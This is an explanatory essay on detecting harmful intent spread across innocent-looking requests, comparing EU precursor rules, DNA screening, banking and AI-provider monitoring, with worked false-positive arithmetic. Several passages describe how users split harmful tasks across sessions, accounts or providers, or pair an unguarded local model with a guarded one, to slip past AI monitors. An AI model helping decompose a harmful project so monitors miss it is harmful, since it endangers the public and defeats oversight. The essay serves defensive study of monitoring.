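# Detecting Harmful Intent Spread Over Many Innocent-Looking Requests, in Chemical Sales, DNA Synthesis, Banking and AI

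## The problem and the systems that already face it

Some harmful projects can be carried out through requests that each look innocent. Terrorists have made explosives from chemicals that were easy to buy, and launderers move money in transfers that resemble any other customer's. Businesses that sell chemicals, make synthetic DNA, distribute prescription drugs or run bank accounts have long had to guess a customer's purpose from requests like these, often because a law requires it. Companies that offer AI models now face the same task with users' questions.

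On New Year's Day 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had used ChatGPT to search for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Euronews' *Soldier who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). A hobby shooter might ask the same questions. He had no criminal history, and neither the FBI nor the Las Vegas police had been watching him, the sheriff said in CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. He had also bought guns and rented the truck, so other businesses had some of the evidence too.

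The case fits the problem less well than some retellings suggest. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the opening example of misuse spread over separate queries, and quotes the milder list of questions. CBS News reports that he also looked into how much explosive he would need and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. Either question might have deserved a closer look on its own. Another example from the paper fits better. People applying for jobs under false identities used AI models at each step of recruitment for help that honest applicants also routinely request, such as drafting cover letters and answering interview questions.

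The Las Vegas sheriff called the bombing the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova (2026), in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, count at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. The count includes plots in which AI played any part, however, and some of the plotters may have asked openly for what they wanted.

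### Distributed intent, and how requests spread

Distributed intent is a harmful purpose that shows only when several innocent-looking requests are seen together. Its opposite is what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls direct harm, where a single message is enough to realise the harmful intent. Distributed intent can also serve purposes other than building a weapon or stealing. For example, *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) covers picture stories made with an image generator, where the hateful meaning lies in the sequence, so checking a single prompt or picture misses it.

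*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) represents a harmful objective as T and the components it requires as c₁, …, cₙ. Each component is benign by itself, but their union is T (c₁ ∪ … ∪ cₙ = T). The person collects the components one at a time, and no single conversation contains T.

The formula leaves out the fact that the same components usually add up to innocent projects as well, which causes most of the trouble in practice. A complete set shows that a person could now do harm, but it is weaker evidence that the person means to. Isak and Dressman accept this and recommend separate signals for what a user has obtained and what the user seems to want. An incomplete set is weaker evidence still, which makes it hard to decide when to raise a flag. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore gives a monitor credit only for flags raised before the harm happens but not too early,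 because flagging the first harmless fragment would be a lucky guess.

A customer can spread requests over time, buying a small amount in March and another in May, or asking an AI one question today and another next week in a new conversation. In banking, a version of this is called structuring, which means dividing a transaction into smaller ones so that none reaches a reporting threshold. A seller who keeps records under the customer's name can in principle add up the purchases. Many AI monitors judge each conversation alone, so they have no record of earlier answers that the user can still combine with new ones.

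Requests to one seller can also be spread over several identities, either because several people are working together or because one person has opened several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, study attacks in which the subtasks run in different user accounts and each transcript looks benign, but the aggregate is harmful. Adding up one customer's requests does not help, since each customer's history is short and clean. The seller has to work out which accounts are acting together, and any attempt to do so risks mistaking benign coordination, in which innocent people behave alike at the same time, for a harmful scheme. For example, a class of students with the same homework will ask a chatbot nearly the same questions on the same evening.

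Finally, a buyer can split an order among several shops or DNA makers so that none of them sees the whole. Detecting this requires combining records from different companies, because better record-keeping at any single seller doesn't help. In AI, the sellers are competing providers, and they face a difficulty that chemical merchants don't, because people can run some models on their own computers, where no provider is watching. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues consider an attacker who does this, using a weak, unguarded model at home alongside a stronger one with safeguards.

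Real schemes mix these forms. Isak and Dressman cite threat-intelligence reports in which the people behind malware campaigns used multiple accounts, sessions or types of model.

### Who watches, what they see and whom they tell

Chemical sellers in the European Union watch for suspicious purchases of explosives precursors. A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that can also be made into an explosive or an illegal drug. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists terrorist attacks that used home-made explosives, including those in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. An EU regulation of 2019 limits what the general public may obtain and provides for reports of suspicious transactions throughout the supply chain. A shop sees the buyer, the product and the amount, and the buyer may state a use. The shop reports suspicious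 transactions to a national contact point, in most countries a police unit, which also takes reports of thefts and disappearances.

Drug precursors come under separate rules. These chemicals are used in medicines, perfumes, batteries, dyes, food additives and many other products (European Parliament, *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, 2025), so a single order is little evidence of harmful intent. The companies that trade in them monitor orders and report unusual ones to national authorities. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), two EU regulations now cover these chemicals, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed merging them.

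Makers of synthetic DNA can learn more from an order than most sellers can, because the order contains the product's sequence. They compare that sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and they check who is ordering. If they still have concerns, US guidance directs them to the FBI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice back to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that a virus could be made using a synthesiser. Private screening software came before the first government guidance, which was voluntary. A 2025 executive order has left the future of the US rules uncertain.

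Drug wholesalers in the United States monitor the pharmacies they supply with prescription opioids. They see how much each pharmacy orders and how often, but not which patients get the pills. Federal rules require them to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration, including orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart from the pharmacy's normal pattern. The pharmacy is a licensed business, and the person who intends harm may be someone the wholesaler never meets.

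Banks see the amount, date and parties of a payment, but often not what the money was for. They start with a know-your-customer (KYC) check of who the customer is and whether their stated purpose is plausible. When something looks wrong, they send a suspicious-activity report to an authority, which in Europe is the national financial intelligence unit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) is its new common rulebook against money laundering. It extends the duty to report to attempted transactions and to suspicions that arise because the bank could not complete its checks. It also addresses payments spread over time by applying the €10,000 threshold for checking an occasional customer whether the money moves in one operation or in linked transactions.

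AI providers see the text of a request, the model's answer and whatever they know about the account. They can refuse, suspend the account or alert the authorities. Relying on refusal alone lets some harmful requests through. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help with attack plans from four widely used chatbots. Conversations sometimes reach the police. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that police in Sydney charged a man in October 2026 after Interpol flagged chats in which he had allegedly discussed shooting up a childcare centre with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He had allegedly talked about the plan itself, so nobody had to infer it from separate, innocent-looking requests.

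Detecting a harmful task split across several AI requests requires stateful monitoring, which means judging each request together with stored evidence from earlier ones, possibly from other accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe an incident in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty victims around the world and hid the operation by dividing it into small tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic identified the misuse only later, by combining evidence from separate sessions.

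### Counting a detector's mistakes

Each of these systems produces flags. A flag is a detector's signal that a request, customer or group deserves a closer look, but it is not proof of harmful intent. In a made-up example, a seller runs a detector over 100,010 customers, ten of whom are planning harm.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful customers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent customers | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
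| All customers | 1,009 | 99,001 | 100,010 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Precision can be low even when both of these rates look good. It is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 9 out of 1,009, or less than 1%. Staff who review every flagged case will see about 111 innocent customers for each harmful one.

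The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, which is about one in 10,000 in the table. If there were 1,000 harmful customers among the same 100,000 innocent ones, the same detector would flag 900 of the harmful customers and 1,000 of the innocent ones, and its precision would rise to 47%.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested their stateful monitor on data in which innocent conversations outnumber harmful ones by ten or a hundred to one. Real traffic very probably contains far less misuse, and they report that the monitor's advantage narrows as the number of innocent conversations grows very large.

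Detection and false positive rates also depend on what one counts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count a whole campaign as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, while they measure false positives per conversation. Both choices are sensible, but a long campaign gives the monitor many chances to catch it, and an innocent person who uses the service every day risks a wrong flag in each conversation. A 1% false positive rate per conversation can therefore mean that well over 1% of customers are wrongly flagged at least once.

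Most detectors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold raises recall but also flags more innocent people. No formula can set the threshold without a judgement about the harm errors cause, and *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* bases the choice on how bad a missed case is compared with a wrongly flagged one. For a possible bomb, many pointless phone calls to customers might be tolerable, but many pointless police visits would be harder to defend.

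### Goods and queries

Chemicals and DNA have to be physically delivered, so the seller needs an address. Before delivery, the seller can also call the customer, ask for a licence or hold the order for a day. Suspicion that arises after delivery can still be useful, because police may still find the material. If material is stolen, the owner can notice that it is missing and report it.

An AI's answer arrives within seconds and, because it is information, cannot be taken back. A provider that wants to stop a harmful project, rather than only investigate it afterwards, has to recognise it while the requests are still coming in. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues make this a condition of any useful monitor, and add that it must not slow the service down for the innocent majority. A chatbot would lose its users if it made them wait for days, as a bank can.

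The answer is also often available elsewhere. OpenAI made this point about Las Vegas: ChatGPT, the company told CBS News, had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The defence has some force. A buyer whom one chemical seller turns away needs another seller, while a person who meets a refusal from a chatbot may need only a search engine. Still, it works answer by answer, and a helper that finds, explains and combines public facts can be worth more than the facts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues offer a way to measure the extra, which they call misuse uplift. For a set of malicious tasks T,

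Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of the tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, and r_weak is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the two are equal, the strong model has added nothing, and a provider that flags people for such questions buys little safety with its false alarms. The quantity is easier to define than to know for a real user on a real afternoon.

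AI providers also serve more people than chemical merchants do, and those people have more varied reasons for asking. The buyer of a controlled precursor can generally cite a trade, a laboratory or at least a hobby, and a regulator can demand a licence. ChatGPT is free to anyone with an internet connection, as Euronews notes. Nurses, novelists, worried parents and students all ask about poisons, and none of them should need a permit. The base rate of harmful intent is therefore likely to be lower for queries than for precursor sales, and a false-positive rate that a chemical merchant could tolerate may be unworkable for an AI provider.

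An AI provider does have an advantage over a merchant. The merchant sees which goods a customer orders, while the provider reads messages in which users sometimes say exactly what they are trying to do, although what they say may be untrue.

The contrast is less sharp when the model acts as an agent, running programs and sending messages on the user's behalf. The provider then supplies labour as well as information, and the work leaves traces such as files and records of the tools used. Isak and Dressman would rather rely on those traces than on what users say about their purpose, because users can easily invent a reason but would find it harder to disguise finished work.

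## Choosing what to watch, as chemical sellers do

A hardware shop sells thousands of products, and its staff cannot study every buyer, so somebody has to decide which sales deserve attention. EU legislators made part of that decision by listing chemicals that can be used to make explosives, and they left sellers to judge the customers.

### Two lists and a suspicion

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) sorts precursors into two lists, with nine entries each at adoption. Private individuals may not buy, import, possess or use chemicals on the first list above a set concentration. A country may license private buyers to exceed the limit for some of these chemicals, after considering the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a weaker product would do. The law allows no licence for the others.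 Anyone may buy the chemicals on the second list, and the seller's only duty is to report what looks suspicious.

Professional users may buy restricted chemicals without a licence, but the seller must ask who they are, what their trade is and what they want the chemical for, and judge whether the answers are consistent. A seller who has checked a customer within the past year can skip the questions, unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

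The duty to report covers both lists, at almost any concentration, and every kind of customer. A transaction is suspicious when there are "reasonable grounds, after taking account of all relevant factors", for suspecting that someone intends the chemical for making explosives illegally. This asks for much less than proof, but for more than a match with a list. The regulation names five signs that sellers should consider:

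- The customer seems unclear about the intended use.
- The customer seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot plausibly explain it.
- The quantities, combinations or concentrations are uncommon for legitimate use.
- The customer will not prove their identity, address or professional status.
- The customer insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) list other signs, including nervousness, odd delivery requests and refusing a weaker product that would serve the stated purpose. A single sign should make the seller more attentive, but it is enough for a report only in some cases. The Commission does not publish all of its advice on recognising suspicious behaviour. It also warns sellers not to apply the signs in a discriminatory way. The warning is needed because one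 published sign is that the buyer is "not a regular type of customer", which a shop assistant could easily take as permission to suspect anyone who looks foreign.

A seller who considers a transaction suspicious must report it within 24 hours to the national contact point, which must be reachable day and night. The seller may refuse the sale but does not have to, so a frightened cashier can complete it and report it afterwards.

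The 24 hours start when the seller becomes suspicious, not when the sale takes place. The Commission also recommends that sellers review past sales, for instance once a week or once a month, and a report that follows such a review would still meet the legal deadline. But it might come too late to prevent an attack. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which evaluated the law's predecessor, found that terrorists sometimes needed only about two weeks to prepare one.

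### Drug precursors: watching trade between companies

Regulators of drug precursors also start from lists, but they mainly watch companies and borders. A 1988 United Nations convention lists chemicals in two tables, which countries put into their own law, often with additions. The EU divides its list into categories with different duties. A company needs a licence to handle the most sensitive chemicals but only has to register for some others.

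An exporting country can notify the importing country of a planned shipment. Officials there check whether the buyer exists and plausibly needs the chemical, and they can object before the shipment leaves. The International Narcotics Control Board, the independent body that monitors how countries apply the UN drug treaties, runs the online system for these notices. It also runs a system that authorities use to alert each other to seizures, thefts and suspicious shipments, including those of unlisted chemicals.

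An explosives contact point has no equivalent of the notice before export, and it depends on far more people. The European Commission's *Application of, and delegation of power under, Regulation 98/2013* (2017) points out that the supply chain for explosives precursors is significantly larger than that for drug precursors, because many explosives precursors are household products. Many of the people who sell explosives precursors are shop cashiers, while a drug precursor official deals mostly with firms that know they are in the chemical trade.

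### A list, a threshold or a judgement

A seller can check a product against a fixed list without knowing any chemistry, an inspector can check the seller, and an honest buyer can find out the rules in advance. But a list is still hard to use, because many everyday products contain listed chemicals. The Commission's 2018 evaluation found precursors in disinfectants, shampoos, printer cartridges and nail polish removers, and cited market research from one country showing that many retailers did not know they sold any. Labelling these products would help staff, but retailers objected that it would also help terrorists.

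A threshold makes a list less burdensome. The limits on concentration let people keep buying ordinary cleaning products, and a limit on quantity can distinguish a household from a factory. American registers of cold-medicine sales use such quantity limits. But a buyer who knows the threshold can stay below it. The European Commission had information that people had tried to obtain precursors at different times and in different quantities and concentrations to avoid being traced or reported. In one attack, every precursor was below the limits at which restrictions began.

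A seller can notice warning signs that no list or threshold covers, such as a story that makes no sense. But judgement varies from one seller to the next, can turn into prejudice, and requires someone to look at the order, which often doesn't happen online. The European Commission therefore suggests that web shops automatically search orders for suspicious combinations of products or several small purchases by one customer, and have trained staff review the results.

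EU law combines all three. Sellers use the lists to decide what to watch and their own judgement to decide whether to report, while the limits spare most ordinary buyers. A seller who has good reason to suspect a customer buying an unlisted chemical therefore has no duty under the regulation to tell anyone.

Legislators made this choice deliberately, dropping a 2010 European Commission proposal that sellers also report suspicious purchases of unlisted chemicals. By 2017 the Commission had come to agree with them. It argued that such a duty would be a disproportionate burden, because sellers do not necessarily know which chemicals can serve as explosives precursors at a given time.

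The argument is good against a duty to investigate every product a shop sells. It is weaker against a duty to report suspicions the seller already has, since a seller can find a customer alarming without knowing the chemistry. But a duty to report could easily grow into a duty to investigate, because a shop that failed to report would have to show that it had suspected nothing.

### When makers move to unlisted chemicals

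Lists also go out of date. Drug makers who cannot get a controlled chemical can often find or order a close relative that no law covers yet. The European Commission's *Commission cracks down chemical supply behind illegal drugs production* describes criminal networks turning increasingly to such "designer precursors", which have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. The Narcotics Control Board has warned of the same shift for years in its annual precursor reports, and it keeps a special surveillance list of chemicals outside the treaty tables so that companies and governments can watch for them.

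Almost nobody needs a designer precursor, so an order for one is strong evidence of harmful intent by itself, whereas an order for fertiliser is weak evidence because nearly all buyers are farmers or gardeners. But the seller or customs officer has to know what the chemical is, and finding out in time is difficult.

The first EU-level assessments of precursors give an idea of the delay. The EU's drugs agency carried them out in 2025, and the Commission then put nine chemicals under control, eight of which are used to make four synthetic stimulants (EUDA, 2026). The controls took effect on 18 September 2026, more than eight months after the assessments, and drug makers had presumably been using the chemicals for some time before the agency assessed them. Part of the delay was deliberate, to give industry four months to adapt.

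The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) is meant to speed this up. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026), the draft would ban designer precursors, with safeguards for legitimate research. Such bans disrupt little honest trade because hardly any exists in these chemicals. Suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register if they deal in more than certain quantities, and online marketplaces would have to check sellers' authorisations before a listing goes live. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the draft in November 2026 by 85 votes to four.

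The same remedy does not work for explosives, because the substitutes there tend to be ordinary products too. The European Commission can get sellers to watch a new chemical fairly quickly, because the European Union regulation lets it add chemicals to the report-only list by itself, with an urgent procedure for sudden threats. A single country can also restrict an unlisted chemical on its own territory. Taking a chemical off the shelves across the EU is slower, because adding it to the restricted list requires new legislation, which the Commission estimated in 2018 usually takes more than a year.

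### What the official evaluations found

Nobody can say with much confidence how well the reporting works. The most detailed public evaluation dates from 2018 and covers the previous law, in force from 2014, which had a similar reporting duty. One European country of five million people recorded close to 150 reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances, most of them from national authorities and the police rather than shops. Elsewhere, reporting varied significantly, and some businesses hardly knew they had to report.

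Countries differed just as much in who they allowed to buy. Among those that licensed private buyers, the share of applications approved ranged from 1% to 86%. Officials differed in whether they granted or refused a licence by default. The 2019 regulation narrowed these differences but still let countries choose between banning and licensing private purchases. France and Belgium ban all private purchases of restricted chemicals, while Sweden licenses four of them and Portugal one, according to the European Commission in November 2025.

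The costs are uncertain too. The European Commission put the annual cost to businesses of reporting at between €96 million and €368 million, with €232 million as the best estimate. If the whole EU had reported at the rate of the country with 150 reports in roughly three and a half years, it would have made about 4,500 reports a year, at around €50,000 each. Either other countries reported far more or, as seems likelier, the estimate is too high. Industry representatives had said that reporting took about a day's work a month, and many small shops surely spend no time on it. Only 24 of the 273 businesses that received the survey answered it, and few of those were retailers.

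The Commission reports that tips from sellers helped to stop several attacks, and names one. In 2015 a shop in Germany reported a suspicious purchase by a customer who had used a false identity, and police arrested a man suspected of planning to bomb a cycle race in Frankfurt. In 2016 a court convicted him of explosives and weapons offences but did not find the plan to attack the race proved, so it is unclear whether the tip stopped an attack.

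One country said that its police cases involving precursors had fallen by a third, but terrorist attacks with home-made explosives in Europe increased over the same years. Neither trend shows the effect of reporting alone, because the law also took chemicals off the market and terrorism has causes that shops can't influence. The evaluation doesn't say how many reports concerned innocent customers or how many led to an investigation. Without these figures, nobody can calculate the system's precision, let alone its recall.

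Better numbers may exist by now. Since 2022, governments have had to send the European Commission yearly counts of reports, and the regulation required an evaluation by February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission was still working on the evaluation. It had already promised in its *ProtectEU* (2025) strategy to propose a revision of the law in 2026. The yearly counts will not be enough unless somebody also records what became of each report.

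### Three plots and the people who noticed

Individual cases show more clearly what a seller can add. In early 2011, Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, tried to order a common industrial chemical and have it sent to a freight company, which would hold it for him. According to the FBI's affidavit, the supplier reported the attempted purchase on 1 February. The freight company sent the package back and called the police. When the supplier asked questions, Aldawsari claimed a connection with a university and said he needed the chemical for personal research off campus. He then cancelled the order and tried another company.

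He had already bought two other precursors in December 2010. FBI agents searched his flat, read his emails and journal, and found notes on bomb-making and possible targets. A jury convicted him in 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and he received a life sentence.

The chemical whose purchase exposed him was on neither of the EU's lists in 2019, so EU rules would not have required a supplier to report the order. It stood out because a private person was ordering an industrial product, having it delivered to a depot, and giving an explanation that did not make sense.

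In November 2003, a group of men in Britain bought a large amount of ammonium nitrate fertiliser from an agricultural merchant and kept it in a rented storage unit in west London. In February 2004, staff at the storage company became suspicious and told the police. Officers secretly replaced the fertiliser with a harmless substance, and an undercover policewoman worked at the reception desk. The police arrested the group at the end of March, and in 2007 a jury convicted five men of conspiring to cause explosions.

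MI5, the British security service, was already following the group's leader, but the storage staff revealed where the fertiliser was. Fertiliser is ordinary at a farm merchant's but rather strange after three months in a city storage unit, so the staff were better placed than the seller to notice it. The EU's reporting duty would not have covered the storage company, because it applies to suppliers of precursors and to online marketplaces. It probably would not have covered the freight company in Texas either.

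On 22 July 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, eight of them with a fertiliser bomb in Oslo. He had rented a farm and set up an agricultural business, which gave him a plausible reason to buy fertiliser, so a seller who checked whether the purchase suited his business would have found that it did. He also made a small purchase from a chemical dealer in Poland, which Norwegian customs picked up through Global Shield, an international customs project that tracked shipments of explosives precursors. Months before the attack, customs sent the Police Security Service a list of people who had bought from the dealer. The list included his name, but the service did not follow it up in time.

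The official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded in 2012 that the service could have become aware of him before the attack if it had worked better, but did not conclude that it could have prevented the attack. An officer who looked him up might have found a farmer who had made a small, legal purchase, and closed the file.

In this case the list produced the right name, but it was one of dozens and nothing set it apart. The supplier in Texas, however, could tell the FBI what was wrong with the order, and a reason like that gives an investigator somewhere to start.

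Cases like these make sellers look better at judging customers than they probably are. Aldawsari and the storage unit became famous because someone got suspicious. There is no comparable record of the shop assistants who noticed nothing, or of the gardeners and hobby chemists whom nervous staff reported by mistake. The 2018 evaluation does mention many cases in which investigators learned after an attack that the terrorists had registered their purchases at different shops under their real names.

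### Subjects instead of substances

AI providers choose what to watch by subject. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself as the areas where the company's models might enable severe harm. Since September 2025, Anthropic's usage policy has named high-yield explosives alongside biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the EU's lists, these documents show everyone roughly where the provider will look. As with the Commission's guidelines, most of the detail about what raises a flag is not public.

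A subject is harder to define than a substance, because a laboratory can measure whether a bottle exceeds the legal concentration but no instrument can measure how much weapons chemistry a question contains. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic described one way to draw the line. They wrote out categories of permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate many examples of each, and trained filters on the examples. In one of their illustrations, a recipe for mustard is allowed and a recipe for mustard gas is not. The categories can be changed more quickly than a list that needs new legislation. But somebody still has to think of each category first, and when intent is distributed over many questions, some of them may not belong to any watched subject.

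Even a question that clearly matches a watched subject is weaker evidence about a person than a purchase is. Buying a restricted chemical costs money and leaves the buyer holding something that can explode, while asking about explosives is free, and people do it after watching the news. A seller can also compare the quantity ordered with the stated use, but a question has no quantity to check.

The warning signs that shop assistants use also work less well for questions to a chatbot. Under the EU rules, a shop assistant should look more closely at a customer who seems unfamiliar with a product's use, because people who buy a specialised chemical normally know what it is for. But people often ask a chatbot about a chemical because they know little about it.

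## Estimating how many innocent people will be flagged

Before building a detector, anyone who can guess the base rate and the detector's error rates can estimate how many innocent people it will flag.

Suppose an AI provider has 10 million accounts, ten of which belong to people planning serious harm. Its detector flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. (Both rates are invented, and measured rates for DNA screening and AI monitors depend a good deal on the test.) The detector would flag nine dangerous accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so about one flag in 11,000 would be correct. At ten minutes a flag, one person would need about eight years to check them all. That reviewer would see roughly one real case a year and would have to recognise it among the innocent ones.

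The provider can add a second check that looks only at flagged accounts and keeps the flag on 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the innocent ones. The table assumes that the second check is independent of the first, meaning that an innocent account flagged by the detector is no more likely than any other innocent account to be flagged by the check.

| | Dangerous accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that are dangerous |
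|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All accounts | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Kept by the second check | about 8 | about 5,000 | 1 in 620 |

If a computer does the second check, the human review shrinks from eight years of work to about five months. But the provider then misses two of the ten plotters instead of one, and each further check would miss some more. A better detector could do the job in one step, but for one in ten of its flags to be right at 90% recall, it could flag only about one in 120,000 innocent accounts.

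Raising the detector's threshold also reduces false alarms, but it makes the detector miss more real cases. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written to advise the US government on lie-detector tests for its staff, gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies also wrongly flags 1,598 loyal employees. A higher threshold reduces that number to 39, but then eight of the ten spies pass. The example assumes a test more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be.

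All these figures are for a single round of screening. If the provider screens every month and flags the same innocent people each time, the yearly total stays at 100,000. It grows to about 1.1 million if each month's errors are independent. In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) criticise a computing society for assuming independent errors when it warned Congress about a proposed antiterrorism system. They think this assumption made the society's estimate of three million wrongly identified citizens a year up to ten times too high.

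### Adding up weak signs

Bayes' rule, written with odds, gives the same results with less work:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | plotter) / P(evidence | innocent person)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how many times more likely a plotter is to produce the evidence than an innocent person is. In the example, the odds that an account is dangerous start at one to a million. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90, for a flag and 0.90/0.05, or 18, for surviving the second check. Multiplying the starting odds by 90 and then by 18 gives about 1 in 617, which agrees with the table.

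The rule also shows how a seller or provider can detect harmful intent spread over many requests. A single sign that is twice as likely from a plotter as from anyone else moves the odds that someone is a plotter from one in a million to one in 500,000, which doesn't justify any action. Ten independent signs of that strength multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and bring them to about one in a thousand. Nearly everyone who shows all ten is still innocent, but a closer look is reasonable.

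Multiplying the evidence from each sign goes wrong when the signs have a common cause. Suppose that 1% of innocent customers and 2% of plotters fly model rockets. Everyone with this hobby shows all ten signs, such as buying fuel and looking for empty fields, and nobody else shows any. Each sign is still twice as likely from a plotter. But anyone who shows one sign shows all ten, so all ten together only double the odds that a customer is a plotter. A detector that doubled the odds for each sign would overstate them by a factor of about 500, and it would do so for 100,000 hobbyists among 10 million customers.

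Real signs usually fall somewhere between these extremes. A rough check is to compare the number of people who show every sign with the number expected by chance. If each of ten independent signs occurs in 1% of innocent people, practically nobody will show all ten by chance. If a detector finds thousands of people who do, they probably have an innocent reason in common, such as a hobby, a trade or a university course.

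German police made a mistake of this kind after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they searched databases for "sleepers", terrorists living inconspicuously until an attack. They collected data on around 8.3 million people, according to *Nothing doing?*, Kant's article for the civil-liberties group Statewatch. About 32,000 men fitted the profile, which BUG's *Verdict on dragnet searches* gives as male, aged 18 to 40, a current or former student, Muslim, and born in particular countries. These five criteria provided less evidence than five independent ones would, because a young man who came from one of those countries to study would often meet them all. The federal police concluded in a classified report that the search had not achieved its aim of finding more sleepers.

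Unusual behaviour is also easy to mistake for evidence of a plot, but it raises the odds that someone is a plotter only if plotters show it more often than other people do. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) points out that the more characteristics a detector considers together, the more likely an ordinary person's combination is to look unusual. Ordinary people travel to new places, withdraw more money than before and phone people they have never phoned.

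### Why card fraud is easier to detect

Card companies have had considerable success finding fraud in payment data, and after 2001 many people hoped that similar methods would find terrorists. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, note that fraud models draw on many thousands of known cases a year. But major terrorist attacks in the United States came only once or twice every few years, and each was planned differently.

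Card companies also find out quickly whether they were right, because they can ask the cardholder about a suspicious payment, and cardholders usually complain if they spot a fraud the company missed. An investigator can't settle a suspicion of terrorism by asking the suspect. Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, adds that a false alarm about a payment takes only a few minutes on the phone, which customers don't resent if it happens rarely.

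Even testing a detector is hard with so few cases. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes a US National Security Agency project that had data on just seven known terrorists. The agency gave its program the data on six of them, then tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phone users.

The 90% recall in the worked example has the same weakness. Even if somebody knew which ten accounts were dangerous and the detector caught nine, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate, because almost every flag is false and staff can investigate a sample. The National Research Council suggests that experts also look for missed cases by reviewing some of the people the detector did not flag, though it admits that their chance of finding any is remote.

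An AI provider faces both kinds of problem. Scam accounts are common and victims complain, so the provider can improve its scam detector in much the same way that card companies improve theirs. Plots to build weapons are rare, and a provider that suspends an account may never learn what the user intended.

### The dispute over data mining against terrorism

Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, distinguish between two ways investigators can use databases: following links from a known suspect, and searching everyone's records for patterns that predict terrorism. They argue that following links might have prevented the attacks of 2001, because two of the hijackers were already terrorism suspects, used their real names in the United States, and shared addresses or a payment card with other members of the group. Searching for patterns at 99% accuracy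 would have flagged about three million Americans, and investigators would have pursued them instead of better leads. A program that simply looked for unusual people would not work either, because terrorists could evade it by behaving normally.

One of Jonas and Harper's examples is less damaging than they suggest. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched American records for traits he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false-positive rate of more than 99%, but that figure is the share of the list that was wrong. The 1,195 innocent people on the list were a tiny fraction of 1% of all innocent Americans. A list on which one name in 240 belonged to a hijacker would have been extremely valuable in August 2001. Their better objection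 is that Asher made the list after the attacks, when the attackers and their methods were known.

In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, Schneier estimates a billion false alarms for every real plot. That is more than the population of the United States because he counts a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events instead of people. Police would presumably group the alarms by person before investigating, so they would have fewer than a billion cases per plot, but even a million would hardly be manageable.

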